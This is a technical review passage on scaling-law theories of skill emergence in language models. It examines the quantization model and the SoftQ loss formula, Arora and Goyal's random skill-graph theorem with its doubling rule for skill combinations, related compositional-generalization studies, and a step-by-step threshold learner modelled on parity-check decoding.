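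Brill and Carlson also gave each cluster an internal hierarchy, built by joining smaller clusters two at a time and adding a hidden variable at each join. The correct answer for a data point depends on the variables for all the joined clusters that contain it. After training neural networks on such data, they could read these variables from the networks' internal activity with a simple linear formula.

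The hierarchy makes it harder to say what counts as an indivisible quantum. Splitting a cluster produces smaller clusters with the same statistical properties, so a researcher could count the whole cluster as one skill or each part as a separate skill. This resembles the feature splitting that complicated Michaud's search for quanta in real models. But Brill and Carlson experimented only on artificial data. They chose the critical value because it makes the model easy to analyze and may allow efficient learning, and neither reason shows that language is near that value.

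### A joint law based on quanta

The quantization model has done well in predicting the combined effect of model size and limited data. Xu and colleagues' formula, in which both resources limit one number of learned quanta, has a more flexible version called SoftQ:

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

where D counts unique tokens, E is the floor and ρ controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other. With ρ = 1, it reduces to the simpler quanta formula.

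To test SoftQ's predictions, Xu and colleagues fitted the constants on models trained with 100 to 300 million unique tokens and predicted the losses of five models trained with 400 million. SoftQ's root-mean-square error was 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the simpler quanta formula and 0.031 for the additive one. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated data, which has seven constants to SoftQ's five, had an error of 0.033. SoftQ also ranked first and the simpler quanta formula second when Xu and colleagues fitted all four formulas to a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues.

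The fitted constants are harder to interpret as facts about skills. For an infinitely large model, SoftQ gives a loss of 0.306 + 2.249/D^0.125, with D in billions of tokens. The exponent of 0.125 implies an α of 0.14. But the floor of 0.306 nats is far below the 1.7 to 1.8 that researchers fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and is implausibly low for the entropy of ordinary text. Too low a floor generally makes the fitted exponent too low, so this α is a poor estimate of how fast skill frequencies fall.

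The formula's success also depends less on quanta than its derivation suggests. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had already proposed a formula that combines parameters and data inside one bracket, without assuming discrete skills. If ρ equals 1 + α, SoftQ becomes their formula with a floor added and the two exponents tied together. Xu and colleagues did not include Kaplan and colleagues' formula in the comparison.

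## How does a random graph of skills and texts turn lower loss into competence?

Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and assume that a model with lower excess loss misunderstands fewer texts. They then prove that if each text calls for a random set of skills, mistakes on a small share of texts can cause high error rates on only a minority of the skills. Any doubts therefore concern the assumed link between loss and misunderstanding, and the assumption that skills are combined at random.

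### Texts, skills and questions

Each text in the skill graph is based on k skills drawn at random. The text requires all of them and comes with multiple-choice questions that test whether a reader has understood it. Arora and Goyal don't specify how the texts and questions are written, and they don't need a list of the skills, as long as there are far fewer skills than texts.

The questions appear during testing, not in the model's training data. The model only has to pick the right answer, not predict the wording of the question. Some skills are hard to test with multiple-choice questions. A question about irony, for example, gives the irony away in one of its options.

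A model's competence at a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill on which it answers correctly. A mistake on a text counts against all k of its skills, even if the model has mastered all but one of them. Measured competence is therefore a lower bound on the model's true competence. *Skill-Mix* (2023) points out that the theory also doesn't require a definition of combining skills.

### How misunderstanding adds to the loss

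Arora and Goyal illustrate the link between loss and understanding with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group. Readers can tell it means the councilmen because they know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen want to avoid violence.

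The example then adds the question "Who feared violence?", with the two groups as options. People are certain of the answer, so its entropy is zero. Language models from around 2016 gave the two options about equal probability, which is a loss of 0.69 nats, all of it excess.

Ordinary text rarely contains such questions, but the same confusion can worsen predictions of nearby text. If the next sentence describes the council's worries, a model that links "they" to the demonstrators is likely to give that sentence's words too little probability. Ambiguous pronouns are common, so a model that can't resolve them has excess loss in many places. Arora and Goyal argue that scaling reduces excess loss and so will tend to make these errors less common.

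They turn this into a formal assumption, which they call cloze sufficiency, after fill-in-the-blank tests. They assume that the model's average loss on the questions is within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess loss on ordinary text. The questions may depend on the model being tested, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy. But two models may then get different questions, so their competence scores are not strictly comparable.

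### What Pinsker's inequality proves

Arora and Goyal support the assumption by proving that if a model's excess loss at some point in a text is ε, there is a two-option question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε).

The question is which of two lists contains the next word. One list has the words that people give a higher probability than the model does, and the other has the rest of the vocabulary. The model's probability for the first list is lower than the true probability by an amount called the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance to √(ε/2) if ε is in nats, so the looser bound √(2ε) also holds. For example, an excess of 0.02 nats means a distance of at most 0.1.

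No other way of dividing the vocabulary gives a larger gap, so a model with little excess loss can't be far off on any yes-or-no question about the next word. But the proof doesn't cover questions about the meaning of a whole text. The square-root limit is also too weak to support the assumption, because halving the excess loss lowers the limit by only 29%.

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, had already derived a square-root bound for more natural tasks. They recast text classification as sentence completion, so that one can classify a film review, for instance, by adding "This movie is" and comparing the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". They proved that a model whose loss is within ε of the optimum has features that can solve such tasks with an error of order √ε.

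A stronger bound holds when the right answer is nearly certain, as it should be for a comprehension question. Yang, Eminyan and colleagues (2025), in *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning*, showed that the greatest possible error rate is then roughly a linear function of the excess loss. If the answer is completely certain, the error rate is at most the excess loss divided by 0.69, so halving the excess halves the limit. An excess of 0.69 nats on Winograd's question therefore permits an error rate of 100%, because a model that gives the wrong answer just over half the probability will always choose it.

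The theorem about skills needs only an upper limit on the number of errors, which this bound provides. However, the bound applies to excess loss on the questions, while the scaling law describes loss on ordinary text. A model might get better at predicting spelling or style without understanding any more texts. The bound doesn't rule this out, so the theory has to assume that the two losses fall together.

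### Does performance follow loss?

Benchmark results only partly support the assumption. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance declined, rose then fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to predict.

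The text used to measure the loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, using a test of conversational question answering. The collection that seemed to give better performance at a given loss changed when they measured the loss on computer code instead of web text. The theory treats excess loss as a single number, so it has to specify which text to use when measuring that loss.

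*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a much tidier relation between loss and performance. When the researchers plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss, models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching limited data, fell on a single curve. For harder tasks, such as mathematics problems and programming, on which small models score close to chance, they measured the probability each model gave to the correct answer and again found a single curve.

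Averaging probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The cloze sufficiency assumption concerns an average over all texts, so irregular results on single tasks don't contradict it. The single curve doesn't confirm it either, because the assumption requires the loss on questions to nearly equal the excess loss, and a curve of almost any shape would be consistent with a weaker relation.

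### Why an average is not enough

Arora and Goyal count a text as a mistake if the model's total loss on its questions is at least 0.5. These texts form the error set, and θ is their share of all texts. If the average loss per text is δ, then θ is at most 2δ.

Arora and Goyal allow the model's errors to fall on any set of texts. If the errors fell at random, the model would fail on about a share θ of the texts for each skill. But the model has learned from texts that belong to the same graph, so its errors may depend on the skills a text requires, in ways that nobody understands.

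If all skills are equally common, each has about the same number of texts, and their error rates still average θ. But the errors could be concentrated in some of the skills. With θ = 0.1, a fifth of the skills could have an error rate of 50% while the rest had no errors.

For k = 8, this worst case would require every text in the error set to draw all eight of its skills from the same fifth of the pool. In a random graph, only about one text in 390,000 does so, while the error set contains 10% of all texts, so randomness limits how unevenly the errors can be spread across skills.

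### The theorem

Let a be a share of the skills for which the theorem promises nothing, and let b be the factor by which the error rate of the other skills may exceed θ. In a large random graph, at least a share 1 − a of the skills have at most a share bθ of their texts in the error set whenever

KL(ab‖a) > H(θ)/(kθ)

where b is greater than 1, ab is less than 1, and

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

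H(θ) = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

KL(p‖q) measures how unlikely a coin with probability q of heads is to land heads in a share p of many tosses. H(θ) measures how many ways there are to choose a share θ of the texts.

For k = 8, a = 0.2 and θ = 0.1, the right side is 0.325/0.8, or 0.406. The left side reaches that value when ab is 0.613, which makes b about 3.07. At least four-fifths of the skills therefore have an error rate of at most about 31%. If θ falls to 0.05, b rises slightly to 3.3, but the limit on the error rate drops to about 16.5%.

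Lowering θ also increases the share of skills guaranteed to meet a fixed standard. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 31% for 80% of skills at θ = 0.1, and for 93% of skills at θ = 0.05. The improvement is gradual, since lowering θ from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces the guaranteed limit for 80% of skills from 31% to 28%.

Goyal told Quanta Magazine that "a very slight reduction in loss" leads to competence at these skills. The reduction is slight relative to the total loss, most of which is the entropy of the text, but the excess loss has to fall by about the same proportion as the error rates.

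The percentages are not estimates for real models. If the loss on the questions equalled the excess loss per token, Chinchilla's excess of 0.25 nats would allow an error set of up to half of all texts (θ = 0.5). With k = 8 and a = 0.2, the theorem gives no guarantee unless θ is below about 0.41. With the revised excess of 0.16, θ could be as high as 0.32, and the theorem would limit the error rate to 82%. According to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, reducing the excess to 0.05, and so θ to at most 0.1, would take about 200 times Chinchilla's parameters and 200 times its data.

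### Proof by counting bad pairs

The proof covers every possible error set at once. Suppose there are a million texts and 10,000 skills, with k = 8, θ = 0.1 and a = 0.2. Any set of 100,000 texts has 800,000 links to skills. For any set of 2,000 skills, each link has a 20% chance of leading to one of them, so about 160,000 links should lead to skills in that set.

Now let b be 3.2, just above the minimum of 3.07. Call the pair of sets bad if at least 512,000 of the links, or 3.2 times the expected number, lead to the chosen skills. The proof then has four steps:

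1. The chance that a given pair is bad is about e^(−kθN·KL(ab‖a)), where N is the number of texts. Here it is about e^(−365,600).
2. There are about e^(N·H(θ)) ways to choose the texts, or e^(325,100).
3. There are only about e^(5,000) ways to choose the skills, because there are far fewer skills than texts.
4. Multiplying these three numbers gives the expected number of bad pairs, about e^(−35,500). The graph therefore almost certainly contains none.

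If more than a fifth of the skills had an error rate above 32%, we could choose 2,000 of them. Each skill has about 800 texts, so each chosen skill would have more than 256 of them in the error set, for a total of over 512,000 links. The error set and these skills would then form a bad pair, which contradicts the fourth step.

The order of events matters here. Nature draws the graph first, and the model may then make its errors on any texts, even the most damaging ones. This is safe because the graph has no bad pairs for any choice of error set. The theorem's condition simply states that the unlikelihood in the first step outweighs the number of choices in the second. (A similar count, with combinations in place of single skills, gives the theory's result for composite skills.)

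Multiplying the chance for one pair by the number of pairs is crude, so the guarantee is looser than it has to be. In a large random graph, one can find the worst case directly. The number of links from a text to any given fifth of the skills follows a binomial distribution, and the most damaging error set is the texts with the most such links. With k = 8 and θ = 0.1, that set gives the chosen skills an error rate of 23%, compared with the theorem's limit of 31%.

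### Texts that need more skills

A larger k tightens the guarantee. The more skills each text draws, the more similar texts become in the share of their skills that come from any given fifth of the pool. A set of texts then has less scope to do unusual damage to those skills. With θ = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the limits on the error rate are:

| Skills per text, k | From the average alone | From the theorem | Exact worst case |
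|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | no guarantee | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 8 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 16 | 50% | 24% | 19% |

Arora and Goyal interpret k as a measure of how complex a text is, so a college textbook would have a higher k than a primary school reader. Their theorem then implies that models learn skills more effectively from complex text. They say this generally matches experts' intuition, but that they know of no scaling-law study that separates texts by quality.

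The conclusion depends on θ being the same for both kinds of text, as Arora and Goyal state. But a model has more chances to make a mistake on texts that need more skills. If it fails to apply each skill correctly 1.3% of the time, independently of the others, it misunderstands about 10% of texts that need eight skills and 19% of texts that need sixteen. For four-fifths of the skills, the theorem's limit is then 31% with the simpler texts and 43% with the more complex ones, so the simpler texts now have the advantage.

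In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque (2025) used a language model to rewrite 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler words and shorter sentences. They then trained models of six sizes, from 28 million to 500 million parameters, on either the original or the simplified text and compared the results.

After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the average scores of models trained on the original text and those trained on the simplified text differed by less than one percentage point at every size. Without this extra training, models trained on the original text did better at most sizes on easy science questions and on tracking objects in a story. Models trained on the simplified text did better at every size on a supplementary grammar test.

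These results give little support to the idea that complex text has a general advantage, but they do not test the theorem closely. The rewriting changed mainly the wording, so the rewritten texts may have needed nearly as many skills as the originals. The theorem's prediction also assumes equal error rates (θ), which Velasco and Roque did not match when they compared models trained on the two versions.

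### What if skills are not drawn at random?

Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine that the theory's assumptions were "not crazy by any means". The most important assumption is probably that the draws are random and independent. Arora also singles out the random combination of skills as the important point in *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs* (2023).

In practice, some skills often occur together. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, labelled instructions with the skills they required and grouped skills that tended to appear in the same instruction. They used these groups to generate 4,000 training examples that combined related but varied skills. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these examples scored 36.3 on a test of complex instructions, compared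 with 30.8 when trained on examples that combined skills at random. The researchers suggest that random combinations can produce incoherent instructions. This is indirect evidence that people don't write texts by drawing skills from a single pool.

Clustering can undo the theorem's guarantee completely. Suppose the skills belong to five separate fields of equal size, and each text draws all eight of its skills from one field. A model could then fail on half of the texts in one field and make no errors in the other four. θ would be 0.1, but a fifth of the skills would have an error rate of 50%, which is the largest share that an average of 0.1 allows.

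Arora and Goyal allow for some of this by dividing the corpus into skill clusters, such as news, mathematics and code. The clusters share the same skills but have separate texts, and the theorem applies within each cluster, using that cluster's θ. However, a scaling law for the whole corpus doesn't predict how quickly θ falls in each cluster, so a model's overall loss could fall while its mathematics barely improved.

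Texts also require some skills more often than others. Arora and Goyal account for this by replacing each skill with a number of identical copies proportional to its frequency. The theorem's guarantee then covers a share 1 − a of skill use rather than of distinct skills. If frequencies followed the quantization model's power law with α = 0.5, the fifteen most common skills would account for four-fifths of all use. With a = 0.2, a model could then fail at every other skill and still satisfy the theorem.

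The theory also simplifies by assuming that every text needs exactly k skills. If half of the texts needed four skills and half needed twelve, the average would be eight. If all of a model's errors then fell on the twelve-skill texts, a θ of 0.1 would produce an average error rate of 15% across skills, because each error would count against twelve skills rather than the average of eight. Arora and Goyal say it would be natural to let k vary, but they don't analyze this case.

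The theory doesn't define a skill either. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) adopts Arora and Goyal's framework and treats skills as reusable procedures, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning, rather than facts. But Arora and Goyal's own analysis of the Winograd sentence includes knowledge about councilmen, permits and demonstrators. The theorem applies under either definition because it uses only the links in the graph.

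The definition of a skill matters for testing the theory, because measuring competence at a skill requires knowing which texts use it. Berthon and colleagues measure competence as the success rate on a set of examples that all require the skill. Such examples are easy to identify in artificial tasks whose instructions name the operations, such as adding to the digits of a number or sorting them. For ordinary text, they suggest asking a strong language model to label the skills. Different labels would produce a different graph, and the theorem applies only if the graph's links are close to random. Arora and Goyal don't identify a list of skills that meets this condition.

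They also do not explain why training reduces the error set. They rely on the scaling law instead of analyzing how a network learns, so the theorem would apply equally to any other reader who misunderstood few texts. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024), Liao, Chang and Hong model the learning process itself on the same kind of graph.

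## Why would competence on combinations keep pace with competence on single skills?

In the random-graph theory, a composite skill is tested in the same way as a single skill. Arora and Goyal define competence at a set of m skills as the share of texts the model answers correctly, among those that require all m. Each text requires k skills, and the other k − m are random. If Winograd's sentence about the councilmen requires five skills, it belongs to the tests for five single skills, ten pairs and ten triples. Arora and Goyal get a guarantee for such sets by joining texts together and then reusing the theorem for single skills.

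### Joining texts

Using the theorem directly doesn't get very far. You could split the eight skills of a text into four pairs and treat each pair as one skill, but then k is only 4. With θ = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the limit on the error rate rises from 31% to 40%. Two sets of four leave k at 2, where the theorem guarantees nothing. Arora and Goyal do better by making the texts longer:

1. Sort the texts into random groups of m and join each group into one long text, keeping all the original questions.
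2. Count a joined text as a mistake if the model's total loss on its questions is at least 0.5, as before. The average loss on a joined text is m times the average on an original one.
3. A joined text uses mk randomly drawn skills. Deal them into k sets of m.
4. Treat every possible set of m as a skill in its own right. Each joined text then has links to k of these new skills, chosen at random, so the theorem applies with the same k.

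The theorem also requires far more texts than skills. This is hard to meet for combinations, because ten thousand skills form 10^8 ordered pairs and 10^32 ordered sets of eight, and the joined texts have to outnumber those. Arora and Goyal can assume there are enough texts because their test texts come from an unlimited supply. The texts don't have to exist, as long as the same random process would produce them.

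### The doubling rule

If a model's average loss per text is δ, at most a fraction 2δ of the texts are in the error set. Suppose a larger model has an average loss of δ/m. Joining the texts in groups of m raises the average loss to δ per joined text, so at most a fraction 2δ of the joined texts are in the error set. Because k and the limit on θ are unchanged, the theorem gives the larger model the same guarantee for sets of m skills that it gave the smaller model for single skills.

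To turn this into a rule about scale, Arora and Goyal assume that ten times the parameters and ten times the data halve the excess loss. With k = 8 and a = 0.2, and starting from θ = 0.1, the limits on the error rate for four-fifths of the sets are:

| Parameters and data | θ | Single skills | Pairs | Sets of four | Sets of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 10% | 31% | 56% | 98% | no guarantee |
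| 10 times | 5% | 16.5% | 31% | 56% | 98% |
| 100 times | 2.5% | 9% | 16.5% | 31% | 56% |
| 1,000 times | 1.25% | 5% | 9% | 16.5% | 31% |

Each row repeats the one above it, shifted one column to the right. Pairs improve along the same path as single skills but stay one tenfold step behind, and sets of four stay two steps behind. In this sense, combinations keep pace with single skills after a fixed delay. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that composite tasks usually come after their parts, which is compatible with a delay. However, the table contains only worst-case limits and doesn't predict when a model will acquire a skill or combination.

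The size of the sets grows roughly as the 0.3 power of scale, which is slower than "doubling" suggests. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each doubling takes about a hundred times as much computation as the last. The factor of two is approximate because it depends on the fitted exponents.

The rule requires a tenfold increase in both parameters and training data, but some restatements require only one. Berthon and colleagues mention only parameters, and Quanta Magazine says parameters or training data. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing both tenfold would halve Chinchilla's excess loss, while ten times the parameters alone would cut it by 18%, and ten times the data alone by 31%.

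Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, point out that emergence under this rule just means that the largest set size with an acceptable error rate grows with the model, without a phase transition. They prefer a definition that produces one.

### Eight skills out of ten thousand

Arora and Goyal illustrate the rule with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10^10 tokens, roughly the amount used for models like GPT-2. Each tenfold increase in data doubles the number of skills in the combinations the guarantee covers, from single skills to pairs, then sets of four, then sets of eight. A larger model trained on 10^13 tokens, closer to the training sets of 2023, should therefore be proficient at most sets of eight.

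There are (10^4)^8 = 10^32 such sets, counting different orders separately. Arora and Goyal compare this with 10^10 × 10^8 = 10^18 and conclude that most of the sets can't have appeared in the model's training data. The 10^18 comes from a formula that multiplies the data by ten for each of the eight skills, although the doubling rule requires only three tenfold increases. It is far too high as an estimate of the amount of training text, but it works as a generous estimate of the number of skill sets in that text. Even if every text required sixteen skills and a new text began at every token, 10^13 tokens would contain only about 1.3 × 10^17 sets of eight.

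Even if order is ignored, the allowance of 10^18 covers only one set in 2.5 billion. So if the assumptions hold, nearly all the sets of eight covered by the guarantee are new to the model.

This is why Arora and Goyal call the result a case of the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky argued that children can learn language from too few examples because evolution gave them a universal grammar. A language model starts training with random parameters, yet it too seems to manage with too few examples, which Arora and Goyal attribute to the scaling law. But the scaling law is an observed regularity, so it can establish that models generalize well without explaining how.

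### Slingshot generalization

Arora and Goyal call this kind of success slingshot generalization. They introduce it with a simpler case, in which each text uses one of S equally common skills. A model trained on all D tokens sees only D/S tokens for each skill, but its average excess loss still falls as D^(−0.28). A model of the same size trained on one skill's share alone would have an excess loss proportional to (D/S)^(−0.28), which is S^0.28 times as high, or about 13 times with 10,000 skills. Training on all the data thus makes the model more competent at each skill than that skill's share of the data would seem to allow.

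If D training tokens are split evenly among S skills, a standard estimate from learning theory puts the error on each skill at about 1/√(D/S). The scaling law appears to predict a lower error once S is well above D^0.44, or about 25,000 skills for 10^10 tokens. Arora and Goyal explain that the two don't really conflict, because the standard estimate assumes a learner that starts with no relevant knowledge. A model can learn structure that the skills share, much as a person finds a sixth language easier to learn than a second. Combinations are their main example, since a particular set of eight skills has practically no training data of its own.

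The factor of 13 is less certain than the general idea because it depends on the same formula, with the same constants, describing both training on a single skill and training on all of them. A narrow task may be easier to learn than language as a whole, which would make the advantage smaller.

### How much of the conclusion is already in the premises?

The test of a single skill is already a test of combinations, because a mistake on a text counts against every skill the text uses. For example, competence at understanding "because" is the success rate on texts that combine it with seven other random skills, so a model can't score well on it without also handling the other seven. Arora and Goyal accept this scoring because they see no general way to decide which skill caused a wrong answer.

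A simple average gives a much tighter limit than the lemma. If all skills are equally common, the error rates for sets of m skills average θ for every m up to k, because every text contains the same number of such sets. In the last row of the table, θ is 1.25%, so fewer than a fifth of the sets of eight can have an error rate above 6.25%, compared with the lemma's 31%. This holds for texts that require all eight skills at once, which is how Arora and Goyal define the test, and it needs neither joined texts nor the random-graph theorem. The lemma's limit is looser because joining texts makes the test harder. A joined text for sets of eight consists of eight passages that use 64 skills between them, and a mistake on any passage can count against the whole text.

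Both calculations depend almost entirely on θ being small. If texts mix skills at random, almost every new text contains a set of eight skills that is new to the model, so a model that understands 99% of new texts is already handling new combinations. The conclusion therefore depends on the link between loss and misunderstanding and on the random mixing of skills. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) also identifies random mixing as the assumption behind Arora and Goyal's claims.

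### Skills in unrelated passages

If one passage in a joined text requires irony and another requires division, the joined text can count towards the pair "irony and division", even though no single passage requires both. This is allowed in the lemma because the skills are drawn independently, so any way of grouping them gives random sets.

The skills in a set often come from different passages. If you assign skills to passages at random, eight to each, both skills in a pair come from the same passage 47% of the time. The chance that a whole set comes from one passage falls to 0.8% for four skills and about one in 550 million for eight. For large sets, then, the lemma describes success on several passages read one after another.

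The single-skill theorem alone gives most of the result for pairs. At θ = 0.05, it limits the error rate to 16.5% for four-fifths of skills. If the model is given one random passage for each of two such skills, the chance that it misunderstands at least one passage is at most 30%, which is about what the lemma guarantees for pairs. This argument covers 64% of pairs instead of 80%, and only 17% of sets of eight. The lemma therefore adds coverage of more sets, but nothing in it requires the skills to interact.

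Arora and Goyal's own demonstration is similar. They made 1,000 composite images, each with a handwritten digit in every quadrant, and labeled each image with just one of its four digits, chosen at random. They then trained a simple classifier on the output of an image model pretrained on other pictures. The classifier's four most likely labels for new images matched the four digits with about 92% accuracy. Because the labels were random, the best prediction gives all four digits equal probability, so the classifier learned to report the whole combination even though each label named only one digit. However, reading the digit in one quadrant doesn't depend on reading the digits in the others.

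*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) reports that language models handled composite tasks well when the component tasks applied to different parts or aspects of the input, but did worse when the components were successive steps of reasoning. Joined passages are an extreme case of the first, easier kind of task.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied the harder kind of combination, in which one skill's output becomes the next skill's input. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems involving data structures such as arrays and search trees, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They trained some versions on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, and others on whole sequences, in which each operation acts on the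 result of the previous one. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

When the sequences mixed insertions and deletions, training on single operations improved performance on them little or not at all. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and largely preserved or improved it on single operations. The gap was widest on tasks that required working through separate branches and then merging the results. There, the model trained on single steps got nearly all of those steps right, but its accuracy on the full tasks soon fell to almost zero as they grew longer. He and colleagues attribute the gap to accumulating errors and to intermediate states that single-step training doesn't cover. These results are consistent with the lemma, which concerns ordinary text and assumes a low error rate on it, but they show that the lemma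 can't be read as a general law that a model competent at the parts will be competent at the whole.

### What a proof of combination has to assume

A theorem can cover real combinations of skills if it specifies what combining means. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with T steps. Each step is one of D possible operations and can use the results of earlier steps, so there are D^T possible tasks. They prove that a suitable learner needs to train on only about D·ln(100DT) randomly chosen tasks to handle a new one, with a failure probability of at most 2%.

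With the numbers from Arora and Goyal's example, D = 10,000 and T = 8, about 159,000 training tasks are enough for 10^32 possible tasks. This is because that many random tasks almost certainly include every operation at every step, and the learner can recombine what it has identified.

The proof relies on strong assumptions, namely that the learner gets unlimited examples of each training task and a few examples of the new one, that the results of all intermediate steps are visible, and that different operations produce distinguishable results. It also concerns an idealized learner and doesn't show that ordinary training finds the same solution. In experiments on two-bit parity puzzles, transformers that saw only the final answers did little better than chance on puzzles absent from training, however many other puzzles they had trained on, while transformers that also saw the intermediate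 steps became nearly perfect. A badly chosen set of training tasks could also make the learner fail, even if the set contained almost every task.

Arora and Goyal avoid such assumptions by leaving "combine" undefined, which lets their theory cover any kind of text. But it also means the theory can't distinguish cases where one skill uses the result of another from cases where the skills merely appear side by side. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) stresses the ability to recognize that a task is composite and match each basic skill to the right step, which the random graph leaves out. Nayak and Varshney add the condition that a model can combine two skills only if enough training texts link them, directly or through a chain of other skills.

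### Where the guarantee stops

A text that requires k skills can't test more than k at once, so Arora and Goyal define composite skills, each a combination of m skills, only for m ≤ k. Joining texts could formally allow larger combinations, but no single passage could require all the skills in one.

The error set also limits the guarantee. If a share θ of the original texts are mistakes, up to a share mθ of the joined texts may contain one. At m = 1/θ, every joined text could contain a mistake, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For θ = 0.1, this happens at sets of ten, and with k = 8 and a = 0.2 the theorem already fails beyond sets of four.

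Arora and Goyal acknowledge several other restrictions. The guarantee applies only to texts from the same distribution as the training data. Many skills and combinations may remain unlearned, and a model may misapply those it has learned on some share of texts. Models tend to learn combinations that include common skills earlier. Arora and Goyal also stress that the results are lower bounds and that real models may do better because of aspects of how transformers work that the theory leaves out. The lecture slides *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding* (Chen and Arora, 2024) also describe the guarantee as a minimum, but they present the doubling rule as the theory's main prediction and the Skill-Mix tests as its verification.

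The lemma covers answering questions about a given text, and Arora and Goyal list text generation as an extension for later work. Quanta Magazine, however, describes the doubling rule as being about generating text that uses several skills. Bubeck told the magazine that the team had proved in theory and confirmed by experiment that models can combine building blocks "that have never been put together". Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, called the work the most rigorous demonstration he had seen that GPT-4 is more than a stochastic parrot, but he was referring to text the model had generated in experiments.

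## What changes when learning on the graph is modelled step by step?

Arora and Goyal take the falling error rate from the scaling law. Liao, Chang and Hong instead place a simple learner on a similar skill graph and track what it learns from each text. In their model, learning one skill can make others learnable, which produces a sharp threshold in the amount of text. Nayak and Varshney add a threshold for combining skills, but it depends on a doubtful assumption about which combinations a model can handle.

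### One unknown skill at a time

The basic learner can pick up a new skill only from a text in which it already knows all the other skills, like a reader who can work out one unfamiliar word from context but not two. Once it has learned a skill, it recognizes that skill in every text, so a text that had two unknown skills may now have only one. The learner goes through the texts repeatedly until none of them has exactly one unknown skill.

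Suppose there are six skills, A to F, and six texts:

| Text | Skills it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | teaches A in round 1 |
| 2 | A, B | teaches B in round 2 |
| 3 | B, C | teaches C in round 3 |
| 4 | A, C, D | teaches D in round 4 |
| 5 | D, E, F | E and F remain unknown |
| 6 | E, F | E and F remain unknown |

The learner never acquires E or F, because every text that needs one of them also needs the other. With a seventh text requiring B and E, the learner would acquire E in round 3 and then F from text 6. Without text 1, the learner would acquire no skills, even though the other five texts cover all six.

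Engineers use the same procedure to recover data lost in transmission. In a low-density parity-check code, each check gives the parity of a few bits of the message. If exactly one of those bits is missing, the receiver can work it out, and recovering it may leave another check with only one missing bit. Unknown skills correspond to missing bits, and texts correspond to checks, so Liao, Chang and Hong could use the standard analysis of these codes.

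### The threshold

Suppose there are R texts per skill, and the number of skills in a text varies randomly around an average of k (a Poisson distribution). Let q be the share of skills that are still unknown. A text that needs a particular skill also contains kq other unknown skills on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−kq). Each skill appears in kR texts on average and stays unknown only if none of them can teach it. After the next round, the unknown share is therefore

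q_new = exp(−kR × e^(−kq))

The process starts at q = 1. With k = 4 and one text per skill, the learner acquires 7% of the skills in the first round and stalls at about 11%. With two texts per skill, it acquires 14% in the first round and knows more than 99% after eight rounds.

The learner understands a new text only if it knows all the skills in it, so it fails on a share 1 − e^(−kq) of new texts. Solving the recursion gives the point at which this share suddenly drops:

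| Average skills per text, k | Threshold, texts per skill | Texts not understood just below it | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.04 | 80% | 26% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 94% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 2.46 | 98% | 0.002% |

When texts average fewer than about 2.7 skills each, the learner improves smoothly, without a jump. Above that average, the number of texts per skill needed for a jump rises steeply, to about 18 for k = 8 and about 430 for k = 12. A million texts and ten thousand skills give 100 texts per skill, which is enough for k = 8 but not for k = 12. Complex text therefore slows this learner down, whereas in Arora and Goyal's theorem it tightens the guarantee for a given error rate.

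The learner also needs some single-skill texts to get started. With an average of eight skills per text, only about 0.3% of texts need exactly one. If every text needed exactly eight skills, as in Arora and Goyal's graph, this learner would never learn anything. Real training is less restrictive, since a network adjusts its parameters a little after every text, including those whose skills it has only partly learned. Liao, Chang and Hong also analyze a learner that can handle two unknown skills at once. With five skills per text, its threshold is only a little over half a text per skill, so the threshold depends heavily on what the learner can do with a text when it knows only some of the skills.

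The theory doesn't reproduce the scaling law. Well past the threshold, the remaining errors come mostly from skills that appear in no training text, and the share of such skills is e^(−kR), which falls exponentially as text is added. This happens because the theory treats all skills as equally common, as does the version of Hutter's memorizing learner whose error also fell exponentially. Liao, Chang and Hong do allow for several classes of skills, such as mathematics and law. If texts mix these classes, learning skills in one class helps the model learn skills in the others, and the classes' thresholds coincide.

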